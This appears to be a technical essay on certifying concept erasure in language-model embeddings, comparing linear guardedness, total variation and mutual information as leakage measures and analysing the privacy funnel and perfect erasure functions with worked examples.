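# Privacy measures from information theory as certificates of concept erasure

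## What has to be certified when a concept is erased?

Concept erasure is a family of techniques that remove one chosen attribute from a machine-learning model's internal representation of its input and try to leave everything else unchanged. A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding, which other programs use for tasks such as screening job applications or predicting a person's profession. The embedding usually encodes more than the task needs. Gender is the standard example, and much of the research uses Bias in Bios, a public collection of short biographies labeled by gender and profession. An employer might want a screening system that cannot use gender at all. An interpretability researcher might remove a concept to see how the model behaves without it.

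Whatever the motive, someone eventually has to say how much of the attribute is left. That turns out to be harder than removing it.

### The setting

Let the concept C be a random variable with k possible values, X the model's original representation, and Z the representation after erasure. These form a chain, C → X → Z, because the concept influences the text and therefore its embedding, and the eraser acts only on the embedding. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) adopts this setting because an eraser should also work on new texts that have no gender label. Labels can help to fit the eraser, but once fitted it takes only X as input. Z therefore depends on C only through X, so erasure can lose information about C but cannot add any.

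Perfect erasure means that Z and C are statistically independent. Short of that, one needs a number for the leak, and the usual choice is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about C that comes from seeing Z:

I(C;Z) = Σ P(c,z) ln [ P(c,z) / (P(c) P(z)) ]

The sum is over all pairs of values, and using natural logarithms gives the result in nats. The result is zero exactly when Z and C are independent. For a concept with two equally common values, it is at most ln 2, about 0.693 nats.

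Total variation distance, or TV, compares two distributions directly. Write P₀ and P₁ for the distributions of Z in the two groups, for instance the erased embeddings of men's and of women's biographies. TV is the largest difference in probability that they give to the same event:

TV = max over A of |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|

*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes it as the largest discrepancy between the two distributions that any test can attain.

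A probe is such a test. It is a classifier that someone trains to predict C from a representation, and its balanced accuracy is its accuracy when all values of C are equally likely. Take a binary concept and a probe that answers "1" whenever Z falls in some region A. It is right about group 1 with probability P₁(A) and right about group 0 with probability 1 − P₀(A), so

balanced accuracy = ½ [1 − P₀(A) + P₁(A)] = ½ [1 + P₁(A) − P₀(A)].

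Now let A range over every possible region. The largest value of P₁(A) − P₀(A) is the total variation distance (if the difference is negative, swap the answers). Hence

best balanced accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2.

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses this identity and also gives the optimal probe, which guesses, for each z, the group under which that z is more likely. A TV of 0.1 therefore means that no probe, however large or well trained, can exceed 55% accuracy when the groups are balanced. With more than two values of C, the optimal probe still guesses the value that makes z most likely, but a single distance between two distributions no longer determines its accuracy.

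The identity also applies when the person using Z has no interest in C. Suppose a company trains a classifier on Z to pick candidates for interview. Being picked is an event in Z, so the rates at which the classifier picks men and women cannot differ by more than the TV between the groups. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) relies on the corresponding inequality, that the distance between groups in a classifier's outputs is at most their distance in the representation. A bound on TV therefore limits the gap between groups in every later use of Z alone.

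### What linear erasure guarantees

The best-known eraser with a proof is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at C if and only if every class has the same mean vector, a condition they call linear guardedness. LEACE achieves this with a formula instead of a training loop. It rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, projects out the directions that correlate with C, and undoes the rescaling. Among affine maps that equalise the means, LEACE changes the data least in mean squared distance. On biography embeddings from the language model BERT, it reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting gender, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes, and the exact equality of means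 holds for the data used to fit the eraser. On fresh data, estimation error can leave some linear signal behind, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*.

A one-dimensional example shows how wide that last gap is. Suppose every man's erased embedding is 0, and a woman's is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both groups have mean 0, so the data are linearly guarded, and erasure has succeeded by that standard. But a probe that uses the absolute value identifies the group every time, so no information about gender has been erased. TV is 1, the best balanced accuracy is 100%, and for balanced groups the mutual information is ln 2, its maximum.

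Even an ordinary classifier can exploit this loophole. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) constructed data in four clusters, one per quadrant of the plane, from which no linear model can predict the concept. A four-class softmax classifier can still identify the quadrant, which determines the concept. This works because picking the largest of several linear scores is a nonlinear step.

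Something similar happens with real models. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) trained a new two-layer neural network to predict each of three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety) from LEACE-erased representations from 13 language models. Across the 39 combinations of model and concept, it scored on average 18.6 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common class.

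### Why a failed probe proves so little

The obvious response is to use stronger probes and erasers that defeat them, but this gives the wrong type of evidence for a guarantee. Avitan and colleagues built such an eraser and allowed it to lower accuracy by up to three points on a concept they wanted to keep. In the 37 settings where the eraser stayed within that limit, the same kind of probe averaged 0.0 points above the baseline, a large practical improvement over 18.6.

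The reason sits in the derivation above. Any particular probe corresponds to one region A, while TV is the maximum over all regions. So what a probe's (true) balanced accuracy establishes is

TV ≥ 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

A successful probe can prove that a concept leaks, but a failed probe cannot prove that there is no leak. A probe with 70% accuracy shows that TV is at least 0.4, while one with 50% accuracy shows only that TV is at least 0, which is always true. The same limit applies to mutual information. Belrose and colleagues describe the information that a restricted family of classifiers can extract as a tractable lower bound on I(C;Z).

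Avitan and colleagues state that their figures are measurements under a fixed probe protocol and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable. The protocol is also biased towards low readings, because for each iterative method they report the step at which the probe did worst. He and colleagues note that a fully optimised logistic regression scores at chance by construction on the data used to fit LEACE. An audit that runs a linear probe on that data would therefore give the same result however much nonlinear information remained.

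Belrose and colleagues observe that a representation could in principle contain C in encrypted form. No feasible probe would find it, yet mutual information and TV would count it in full. It is debatable whether an auditor should care about a leak that nobody can exploit. If not, I(C;Z) is too strict a criterion. But dismissing the leak requires showing that the remaining information is out of reach for everyone. Testing with a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, as the MANCE experiments did, doesn't show this.

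### What counts as a certificate

A cautious publisher of embeddings needs a proven upper bound on leakage. A certificate states this bound, the assumptions of its proof and, if the bound depends on samples, a confidence level.

Jovanović and colleagues set a stricter standard for what they call a practical certificate. It must be a number, computed from a finite dataset, that with high probability exceeds the unfairness of every possible downstream classifier. The computation can't assume anything about the distribution of the data or the type of classifier. The number must also be below 1 on real data, because unfairness is a difference of two probabilities and can never exceed 1. Many earlier methods don't meet this standard. They correctly prove that the optimal probe's accuracy bounds the unfairness, but then substitute a small trained network for the optimal probe. The network's accuracy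 is only a lower bound on the optimal probe's accuracy, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting number bounds the unfairness.

This can happen even when the statistics are careful. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose both a limit on unfairness and a confidence level. The method trains an adversary on one part of the data, measures on a separate part how well it tells the groups apart, and puts a confidence interval around the result. If the upper end exceeds the limit, the method rejects the representation. Using separate data addresses overfitting, which had made earlier estimates too optimistic. But the proof assumes an optimal adversary, and in practice the method uses a trained one. A 95% confidence level would then account for sampling error but not for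 the chance that a better adversary exists. Luo and colleagues also considered theoretical upper bounds that need no adversary, but found them typically too loose to be useful.

Other guarantees assume the property one would like to check. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an autoencoder, a network that compresses X into Z and then rebuilds X from Z and C together. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and Z is independent of C, then Z retains as much about X as any deterministic representation independent of C can. This result shows what erasure preserves, but it assumes independence, and they note that training on finite samples may not achieve it.

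### The concept channel and the representation channel

If measuring the leak is so hard, perhaps one could calculate it, given that the designer knows exactly what the eraser does. Here two different objects are easy to confuse. In information theory a channel is a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. The representation channel is the distribution of Z given X, which is simply the eraser, and its designer can write it down. The concept channel is the distribution of Z given C. It combines the eraser with the way texts about men and women happen to differ:

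P(z|c) = Σ P(z|x) P(x|c), summed over x.

The second factor, P(x|c), is a fact about the world, and nobody has it in full.

A crude text embedding might record only whether a biography reads like a nurse's or a surgeon's. Suppose an eraser keeps this label with probability ¾ and swaps it with probability ¼, and runs on two collections of biographies. Each collection is half women and half men, but gender is more closely tied to profession in one than in the other.

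| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women's / men's biographies that read like a nurse's | 80% / 20% | 55% / 45% |
| I(X;Z) | 0.131 nats | 0.131 nats |
| TV between the genders in Z | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Best balanced accuracy for gender | 65% | 52.5% |
| I(C;Z) | 0.046 nats | 0.0013 nats |

Both columns have the same eraser and the same overall mix of texts, so any quantity computed from those two alone is also the same. However, the leak about gender differs by a factor of six in TV and more than thirty in mutual information. A designer who tested on collection B and deployed on A would be badly wrong about the concept channel, even if they had made no mistake about the eraser.

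The representation channel still gives a bound. Its output distributions for the two possible inputs are at a TV distance of 0.5, and the distributions for the two genders can't be further apart than that in any collection of texts. The best balanced accuracy for predicting gender is therefore at most 75%. But the same ceiling applies to predicting the profession and every other property of the text that X might encode. To lower it to 55%, the designer would have to swap the inputs 45% of the time, which would ruin the embedding for its intended task.

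LEACE is at the opposite extreme. Its representation channel is a known, fixed formula that maps each x to a single z. If two texts have different erased embeddings, the TV between their output distributions is 1, so the ceiling is 100% and the bound is vacuous. Any protection LEACE gives is in the concept channel and depends on how the data are distributed.

### Two tests for a measure of leakage

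Whether a measure of leakage can serve as a certificate therefore depends on what a small value guarantees about the best possible probe and on what someone must know to establish that the value is small.

Linear guardedness is easy to verify because it only requires computing class means, but equal class means don't rule out a perfect nonlinear probe. For a binary concept, total variation determines exactly how well the best probe can do, but verifying that it is small requires the full distribution of Z in each group, which for BERT has 768 dimensions. Mutual information depends on the concept channel in the same way and is notoriously hard to estimate from samples. Because it is an average, it is also less clear what a small value rules out. Privacy research has also developed worst-case measures, some of which a designer can bound from the representation channel alone, without knowing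 P(x|c). Such a bound is easy to verify, but it limits what Z reveals about everything in X, including the useful content.

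## What does a small mutual information promise, and what can it hide?

A proven upper bound on mutual information is hard to get, but anyone who has one also has a ceiling on the accuracy of every probe. The step from one to the other is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates two ways of comparing distributions. One is total variation. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), which is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities when the data come from P. Pinsker's inequality is

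D(P‖Q) ≥ 2 TV(P,Q)².

Mutual information is itself a divergence of this kind. It compares the actual joint distribution of C and Z with the one they would have if they were independent but individually unchanged. For a balanced binary concept, the actual distribution gives the pair (c, z) probability P_c(z)/2, while the independent one gives it [P₀(z) + P₁(z)]/4. The difference is |P₁(z) − P₀(z)|/4 for either value of c. To get the TV, add up these differences over all pairs and halve the total. The result is exactly half the TV between the two groups, a step that *Cryptographic and Information-theoretic Security Capacities for General Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channels* (2026) also uses for a secret message with two equally likely values. Pinsker's inequality then gives

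I(C;Z) ≥ 2 (TV/2)² = TV²/2, and therefore TV ≤ √(2 I(C;Z)).

If I(C;Z) is at most 0.005 nats, TV is at most 0.1, and no probe can exceed 55% accuracy on balanced groups. Because the bound on TV scales with the square root of mutual information, lowering that ceiling to 51% requires a mutual information of at most 0.0002 nats, twenty-five times less. Above 0.5 nats, the bound no longer limits probe accuracy, since it permits a TV of 1.

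### The case for mutual information

Researchers in fair machine learning used I(C;Z) as a training target before they had this kind of guarantee. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* that the usual justification was the data processing inequality, by which no computation on Z can add information about C. That inequality alone doesn't limit the gap between the rates at which a classifier selects two groups. Gupta and colleagues proved that a small I(C;Z) does limit this gap, with an argument that also uses a sharpened form of Pinsker's inequality.

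Cryptographers had reached a similar result. In *A Cryptographic Treatment of the Wiretap Channel*, Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy (2012) studied an eavesdropper who receives a noisy copy of a transmission. Cryptography's standard requirement here is semantic security, which means that seeing the copy should give the eavesdropper almost no advantage in computing any function of the message. They proved that this is equivalent to requiring the mutual information between the message and the copy to be small for every possible distribution of messages.

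An adversary may also care about something other than guessing correctly. In *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) consider an adversary who holds a belief about C, meaning a probability for each value, and pays a cost that depends on this belief and on the truth. The adversary picks the belief with the lowest expected cost, then picks again after seeing Z. The average drop in cost is what the leak is worth to them. If the cost always lies between −L and L, then

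average gain ≤ 2√2 · L · √I(C;Z).

The proof takes one output z at a time. The gain from seeing z is at most 4L times the TV between the distributions of C before and after seeing it, and Pinsker's inequality bounds this TV by a constant times the square root of the KL divergence. The average of these divergences over all z is I(C;Z). Because the square root is concave, the average of their square roots is at most the square root of I(C;Z), which bounds the average gain. For log loss, which is minus the log of the probability the adversary gave to the true value, the average gain is exactly I(C;Z).

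The theorem's constants make its bound loose. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so L = 1, and I(C;Z) is 0.0069 nats. The theorem then limits the gain to 24 percentage points of accuracy, whereas bounding it directly through total variation gives 5.9 for a balanced binary concept. Still, I think the theorem is the best argument for mutual information as a general-purpose measure, because the designer only needs to know how large the adversary's loss can be, not what the adversary wants. Makhdoumi and colleagues use it to justify the privacy funnel, which minimises I(C;Z) while keeping a set amount of information about X.

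Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, chose mutual information mainly because it is tractable, and they acknowledge that it has caveats as a measure of privacy. In their experiments on US census records, with gender as the secret, it tracked how well attacks worked. Their own representations had an estimated leak of 0.01 to 0.08, and a random forest trained to recover gender was 60% to 64% accurate, below the 67% from always guessing the majority. For two earlier methods, the estimated leak was 0.28 to 0.63 and the attack's accuracy was 79% to 95%. These results certify nothing, because they rely on estimates and trained attackers, but the measure did separate good erasers from bad ones when the difference was large.

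### Two leaks with the same average

Mutual information is less reassuring when the leak is small. For example, Z could leak a balanced binary concept C in either of two ways. In *rare disclosure*, Z equals C with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank. In *label flipping*, Z always gives a value for C, but that value is wrong with probability 0.4412.

| | Rare disclosure | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|
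| I(C;Z) | 0.0069 nats | 0.0069 nats |
| TV between the groups | 0.01 | 0.118 |
| Best balanced accuracy | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Greatest certainty about any one person | 100% | 55.9% |

The mutual information of rare disclosure is 0.01 × ln 2 ≈ 0.0069 nats, since one case in a hundred removes all the uncertainty and the others remove none. The best probe is right in that one case and guesses in the rest, so its accuracy is 0.01 + 0.99/2 = 50.5%. With label flipping, the best probe predicts the label it sees and is right 55.88% of the time. Seeing the label reduces the uncertainty only slightly, again by 0.0069 nats.

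In a collection of a million biographies, rare disclosure would reveal the gender of about 10,000 people beyond doubt. Label flipping would give a weak hint about everyone and expose nobody. The two are indistinguishable in I(C;Z) because it is an average over outputs:

I(C;Z) = Σ P(z) D( P(C|z) ‖ P(C) ).

Rare disclosure has a few very large terms in this sum, and label flipping has many small ones.

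These examples are in fact the two extremes. Let e be the chance that the best guess is wrong after a particular output, so that the remaining uncertainty is h(e) = −e ln e − (1−e) ln(1−e). This function is concave and lies on or above the straight line 2e ln 2 for e between 0 and ½. The average of e over all outputs is (1 − TV)/2. Averaging the line and the curve gives

ln 2 − h((1 − TV)/2) ≤ I(C;Z) ≤ TV × ln 2.

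Label flipping attains the left-hand side because every output leaves the same uncertainty. Rare disclosure attains the right-hand side because every output removes either all of the uncertainty or none of it. For a balanced binary concept with 0.0069 nats of leakage, the best possible accuracy is therefore between 50.5% and 55.9%. Pinsker's simpler bound also gives 55.9%, so it is almost as tight at this level of leakage. The right-hand inequality also implies that if the mutual information is 0.3 nats, some probe reaches at least 71.6% accuracy, even if nobody has found it yet.

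Which leak is worse depends on who is using Z. An employer worried about unequal interview rates should prefer rare disclosure, because no selection rule based on Z can then separate the groups by more than one percentage point, compared with almost twelve under label flipping. A person with a secret would probably prefer label flipping. An adversary who gains 1 for exposing someone correctly, loses 100 for a false claim and can also stay silent should speak only when more than 99% sure. Label flipping never makes the adversary that sure, but rare disclosure does in one case out of a hundred. Makhdoumi and colleagues' theorem applies here, but with L = 100 it only limits the average gain to about 24, although even perfect knowledge would bring a gain of just 1.

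Ngo, Östman and Graell i Amat (2024) make the same criticism more generally in *On Local Mutual-Information Privacy*. They ask how well single outputs can distinguish two inputs when the mutual information is below a given limit for every distribution of inputs. With a limit of 0.0069 nats, their formula still allows an output that occurs 1.9% of the time under one input and never under another, so seeing that output rules out the second input. They call low mutual information a weak notion of privacy and advise against designing for it, though they keep it as a tool for analysis. Some mechanisms with low mutual information do protect better than this. In their comparison, adding Gaussian noise gave much better protection than the worst case at the same mutual information. But relying on that protection requires knowing that the mechanism adds Gaussian noise, which the mutual information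 alone doesn't establish.

### Secrets with many possible values

Small mutual information can hide how certain an observer becomes about a binary concept, though the effect on the observer's accuracy is modest. The effect on accuracy can be enormous when the secret has many possible values. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives the standard example, which *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) uses as evidence against mutual information.

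Let the secret be a random 64-bit number. The divisibility channel outputs the secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise outputs 1. The nine-bit channel always outputs only the secret's first nine bits.

The divisibility channel reveals all 64 bits in one case out of eight, which contributes 8 bits on average. Learning that it did not happen in the other cases adds a little, for a total of 8.17 bits, or 5.66 nats. The nine-bit channel leaks 9 bits, or 6.24 nats, so it is slightly worse by mutual information. But an observer of the divisibility channel can name the secret at least one time in eight, while an observer of the nine-bit channel must guess the other 55 bits and has about a 1 in 36 quadrillion chance of being right.

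Smith shows that there is little room for a better formula for turning mutual information into guessing probabilities. Fano's inequality, the classical result of this type, uses the remaining uncertainty to give a lower bound on the probability of a wrong guess. It limits the chance of a correct guess to 14.3% for the divisibility channel and 15.6% for the nine-bit channel. The limit is nearly right for the divisibility channel, so nobody could tighten the inequality much in general, but it is far above the true chance for the nine-bit channel. Any guarantee based on mutual information alone must therefore allow for rare, complete disclosures.

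Issa and colleagues draw two objections from this comparison. First, a leakage measure should not misjudge systems that we understand well, and mutual information ranks these two systems in the wrong order. Second, a designer should be able to explain what an upper bound on the measure guarantees, but the established meanings of mutual information come from data transmission and compression, which don't involve an adversary trying to guess a password.

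I find the second objection less convincing for concept erasure than for passwords. Pinsker's inequality does supply a guarantee about guessing. A probe's answer is correct or incorrect, which makes "correct" an event in the pair (C, Z), and for k equally likely values its probability would be 1/k if C and Z were independent. Hence

best balanced accuracy ≤ 1/k + √(I(C;Z)/2).

For gender, where k = 2, this bound is the same as the earlier one and close to the best possible. It is useless for Smith's secret because several nats have leaked, which pushes the bound above 1. The guarantee about accuracy is good if the eraser is supposed to remove a binary attribute and leaks only a few thousandths of a nat. But if it is supposed to hide the author's identity among millions, it may reveal a sizable fraction of the authors outright even when the average leak is only a few nats.

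### Rare concepts

The formulas so far assume groups of equal size. Mutual information depends on how common the concept is, while TV and best balanced accuracy do not, so the conversion between them has to change. Let π be the share of cases with C = 1. The overall distribution of Z is then a mixture of P₀ and P₁, which lies at a TV distance of π·TV from P₀ and (1−π)·TV from P₁. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each group and weighting by its share gives

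I(C;Z) ≥ 2π(1−π) TV², and therefore TV ≤ √( I(C;Z) / (2π(1−π)) ).

For π = ½ this is the old bound, but it rises quickly as one group becomes rare. Suppose 1% of texts come from people with a certain illness, and the erased representation contains the diagnosis with 22% of the labels flipped. A probe that predicts the label it finds there has a balanced accuracy of 78%. An employer who picks the people labeled healthy would pick 78% of the healthy and only 22% of the ill. Yet I(C;Z) is 0.0070 nats, practically the same as in the two running examples. With equal groups, the same flip rate would give 0.166 nats.

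The calculation is correct. Even fully disclosing this diagnosis would reveal only 0.056 nats, because most people are healthy and an observer who assumes so is rarely wrong. Someone labeled ill has a 3.5% chance of being ill, up from 1%. The figure of 0.0070 nats fairly measures how much beliefs change on average, but it is a poor guide to how differently a system could treat the two groups.

Gupta and colleagues include π explicitly in their theorem. For small leaks, their version permits a gap about twice as large, because the proof bounds the gap by the sum of absolute differences between the distributions, which is twice the total variation distance. With more than two groups, their guarantee weakens as the smallest group's share shrinks. Luo and colleagues use this theorem for a variant of their own guarantee. They note that the theorem bounds an increasing function of the gap, so one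 must invert that function to bound the gap itself.

Bellare and colleagues met the same problem with messages. Their field had long measured leakage for uniformly random messages, but real messages, such as votes, are not random. They constructed an encryption function that is secure by the usual measure for random messages but insecure for others, so they require the mutual information to be small for every message distribution. For a binary concept, a simpler remedy is to reweight the groups to equal size before calculating I(C;Z). This leaves P₀ and P₁ unchanged, and the bound √(2I) then applies whatever the concept's share in the population where someone later uses Z, as long as the concept channel stays the same.

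## What does the privacy funnel optimise, and does its solution carry a certificate?

A designer can bring I(C;Z) to zero by replacing every embedding with the same constant, but then Z is useless. The privacy funnel, which Makhdoumi and colleagues introduced in 2014, rules this out by setting a minimum for the information kept about X:

minimise I(C;Z) over all erasers P(z|x), subject to I(X;Z) ≥ u.

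The designer chooses u, the required utility. Mutual information can stand for utility when a recipient of Z wants to predict X and is scored by the log loss from the previous section. The lowest achievable average loss is the conditional entropy H(X|Z), the uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Z. Since I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), where H(X) is the uncertainty before seeing Z, an upper limit on this loss is equivalent to a minimum for I(X;Z).

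*Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015) reverses the problem by fixing a leakage budget and maximising utility. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, formulates concept erasure this way.

The funnel swaps the objective and the constraint of an older problem, the information bottleneck. In the bottleneck, C is something one wants to predict, so the designer compresses X by minimising I(X;Z) while keeping I(C;Z) at or above a set minimum. *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) describes how the two problems are related. If every possible eraser is plotted as a point, with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(C;Z) on the vertical, the points fill a convex region. The bottleneck's solutions lie along the upper edge of this region and the funnel's along the lower edge.

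The region is convex because a designer can toss a coin to choose between two erasers and publish the result with the output. Utility and leakage are then both averages of the two erasers' values. But the best eraser can still be hard to find. A search usually adjusts the table P(z|x) directly, and averaging two tables hides which eraser produced the output. For example, suppose X is binary, one eraser reports X, and another reports the opposite value. Both preserve X completely, but the table halfway between them outputs each value with equal probability, whatever X is. The tables with enough utility therefore don't form a convex set, and a search can get stuck at a local optimum.

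### Merging outputs one pair at a time

Makhdoumi and colleagues adapted a greedy algorithm from the bottleneck literature. It starts with Z = X, so every value of X has its own output. At each step it merges the pair of outputs that reduces I(C;Z) the most, considering only mergers that don't lower I(X;Z) below u. It stops when no permitted merger remains.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use an example with four points that shows the algorithm at its best. Let the points be the biographies of a female nurse, a female surgeon, a male nurse and a male surgeon, all equally likely, and let gender be the concept. X contains 2 bits (one bit is 0.693 nats), of which gender is 1. Suppose the designer wants to keep 1 bit. Merging the two women would reduce utility by half a bit and leave the leakage at 1 bit. Merging the two nurses reduces utility by the same amount but halves the leakage, so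 the algorithm merges them first. It then merges the two surgeons, which leaves a leakage of zero and a utility of 1 bit.

Choosing the best merger at each step may not produce the best eraser overall. The algorithm also never randomises, because it maps every x to exactly one output. Makhdoumi and colleagues tried it on the 1994 US census data, treating age and income level as private and releasing a modified version of age, gender and education. They also ran a version that looks for high leakage at the same utility. The gap between the two curves indicates how much privacy a careless design could lose.

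A certificate is valid even if the eraser isn't optimal. A suboptimal eraser leaks more than it must or keeps less than it could, but anyone who has the eraser can still calculate I(C;Z) exactly, provided they also know the joint distribution of C and X.

### How little an eraser can leak

Let ε(u) be the smallest leakage of any eraser with utility at least u. Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, proved that

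max{0, u − H(X|C)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(C;X) / H(X).

The lower bound follows from the identity I(C;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|C), which holds because Z depends on C only through X. The last term is how much Z reveals about X to someone who already knows C, which can't exceed H(X|C). So if the utility I(X;Z) is above H(X|C), Z must reveal at least the difference about the concept C.

The upper bound follows from a crude eraser that outputs X in a randomly chosen fraction u/H(X) of cases and a blank in the rest. Its utility is u, and it leaks (u/H(X)) · I(C;X).

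Calmon and colleagues show that each bound is exact for some data. If X consists of C and an independent part W, an eraser can release W and leak nothing, which attains the lower bound. If X is a function of C, everything in X is about the concept, so leakage equals utility and attains the upper bound. In the four-point example, ε(u) lies between max{0, u − 1} and u/2 bits.

Neither formula certifies a particular eraser, since both concern the best one. In the four-point example, an eraser that publishes only the gender has 1 bit of utility and 1 bit of leakage, which is twice the upper bound on ε(1). Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call u · I(C;X)/H(X) the minimum leakage in one passage, but by their own lemma it is an upper bound on that minimum.

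### When perfect erasure leaves something useful

For which data can an eraser leak nothing and still keep something? Seeing an output z changes an observer's beliefs about X from P(x) to P(x|z). Their beliefs about C stay the same if, for every c,

Σ P(c|x) [ P(x|z) − P(x) ] = 0, summed over x.

The change in beliefs must therefore be a vector that the matrix of probabilities P(c|x) maps to zero. *On Perfect Privacy* (2017) states that perfect erasure with non-zero utility is possible exactly when a non-zero vector of this kind exists. One always exists if X has more possible values than C. If both are binary, one exists only if X and C were independent to begin with. An eraser therefore can't completely remove gender from the crude nurse-or-surgeon label of the first section without destroying the label.

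Calmon and colleagues prove that the condition is sufficient by constructing an eraser that outputs one bit. The bit is 1 with probability ½ + t·f(x), where f averages zero within every group and t is small enough to keep the probabilities valid. The bit is therefore 1 half the time in every group. The bit may preserve very little, and their lower bound on the useful information can be arbitrarily small when some value of X is very rare. They warn that the result may not hold when the sets of values are infinite.

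For data that fail the condition, processing many records together can lower the ratio of leakage to utility. In collection A of the first section, where 80% of women's and 20% of men's biographies read like a nurse's, an eraser for single records can bring this ratio down to 0.36 or lower. The theorem of Calmon and colleagues raises this figure to the power of the number of independent records, so for ten records processed jointly the ratio can fall to 0.00004 or lower. However, the theorem bounds only the ratio, and the utility itself may be tiny.

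The condition for perfect erasure is the same under mutual information, total variation and every other leakage measure that is zero exactly when the variables are independent. *On Privacy Mechanism Design Under a Bounded α-Lift Leakage Constraint with χ²-Utility* (2026) finds the same matrix condition for a measure that constrains each output separately.

Requiring exactly zero leakage simplifies the search. The beliefs about X that leave C's distribution unchanged form a polytope, a region with flat sides and corners. Utility is highest when each output leaves as little uncertainty about X as possible, and entropy is lowest at corners because it is concave. The designer can therefore list the corners and use a linear programme to choose how often to use each, so that the beliefs average to P(x). In the four-point example, every corner gives probability ½ to one woman and ½ to one man, so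 every output stands for a mixed pair. But the list can be long, since k groups of n points each with no overlap give nᵏ corners.

### Perfect erasure functions

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this list with a method they call perfect erasure functions. They assume that X has finitely many values and that no value occurs in more than one group. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how probable each point is within its group.
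2. Check whether the groups have the same probabilities up to relabeling. If they do, match each point in each group with an equally likely output from a common set. All groups then produce the same distribution of outputs, so the leakage is zero. Because the matching is one-to-one within a group, the utility reaches H(X|C), the most that perfect erasure allows.
3. If the probabilities differ, choose a common output distribution Q and spread each group's probability over the outputs until it matches Q. The joint distribution of points and outputs that results is called a coupling. A minimum-entropy coupling splits the points as little as possible and therefore preserves the most information for this Q. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but a fast greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits.
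4. Choose Q by comparing the groups' own distributions with a candidate from Bayesian optimisation, which tests a small number of options and uses a statistical model to decide where to look next.

The eraser then draws an output for each x according to its group's coupling. Leakage is zero for any Q and any valid coupling, because every group's outputs have distribution Q. A poor choice in the last two steps only reduces utility.

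Suppose that women are still half nurses and half surgeons, but men are ¾ surgeons and ¼ nurses. H(X|C) is now 0.906 bits. Using the women's distribution as Q preserves 0.656 bits, and using the men's preserves 0.561. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state that the full 0.906 bits are out of reach when groups have different probabilities. But their argument assumes that each x has a single fixed output. A random eraser with a third output does reach the bound:

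| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeon | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Female nurse | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Male surgeon | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 |
| Male nurse | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of outputs, women and men alike | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |

The outputs are equally frequent for both genders, so they reveal nothing about gender. But someone who knows the gender can always work out the profession from the output, which is what a utility of H(X|C) means.

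The construction extends to any finite groups that don't overlap. For each group, it divides a line of length 1 into segments whose lengths are the probabilities of the group's points. It then cuts the line into pieces at the boundaries from all the groups. To erase x, it chooses a uniformly random position in x's segment and outputs the piece that contains it. The position is uniformly distributed within every group, so C and the output are independent. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues leave the best Q for unequal groups as an open question. The lengths of these pieces give an optimal Q if Z can take enough values.

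An eraser with high utility in this sense can still produce a worthless output. In the original four-point example, an eraser could merge the female nurse with the male surgeon and the female surgeon with the male nurse. Leakage would again be zero and utility 1 bit, but the output would contain no information about profession. An employer who screens candidates by profession could use only the eraser that merges people of the same profession, yet both erasers have the same score under the funnel's objective. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that when all points in a group are equally likely, any one-to-one matching works equally well.

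### From known distributions to real embeddings

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared their method with five others. INLP, or iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a linear classifier for the concept and projects out the directions it used. LEACE is the linear eraser from the first section. FaRM and KRaM train nonlinear erasers with objectives from rate-distortion theory, the study of lossy compression. DCA is a solver for the privacy funnel.

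The first tests used artificial three-dimensional data with two non-overlapping groups of 10,000 samples each. INLP, LEACE and DCA kept much of the information about X but leaked a lot about the concept. FaRM and KRaM erased the concept well but greatly reduced utility. The perfect erasure functions showed no leakage and reached the theoretical maximum utility when the groups had matching probabilities. When the probabilities differed, leakage remained zero but utility fell short of the maximum, although Bayesian optimisation improved it slightly.

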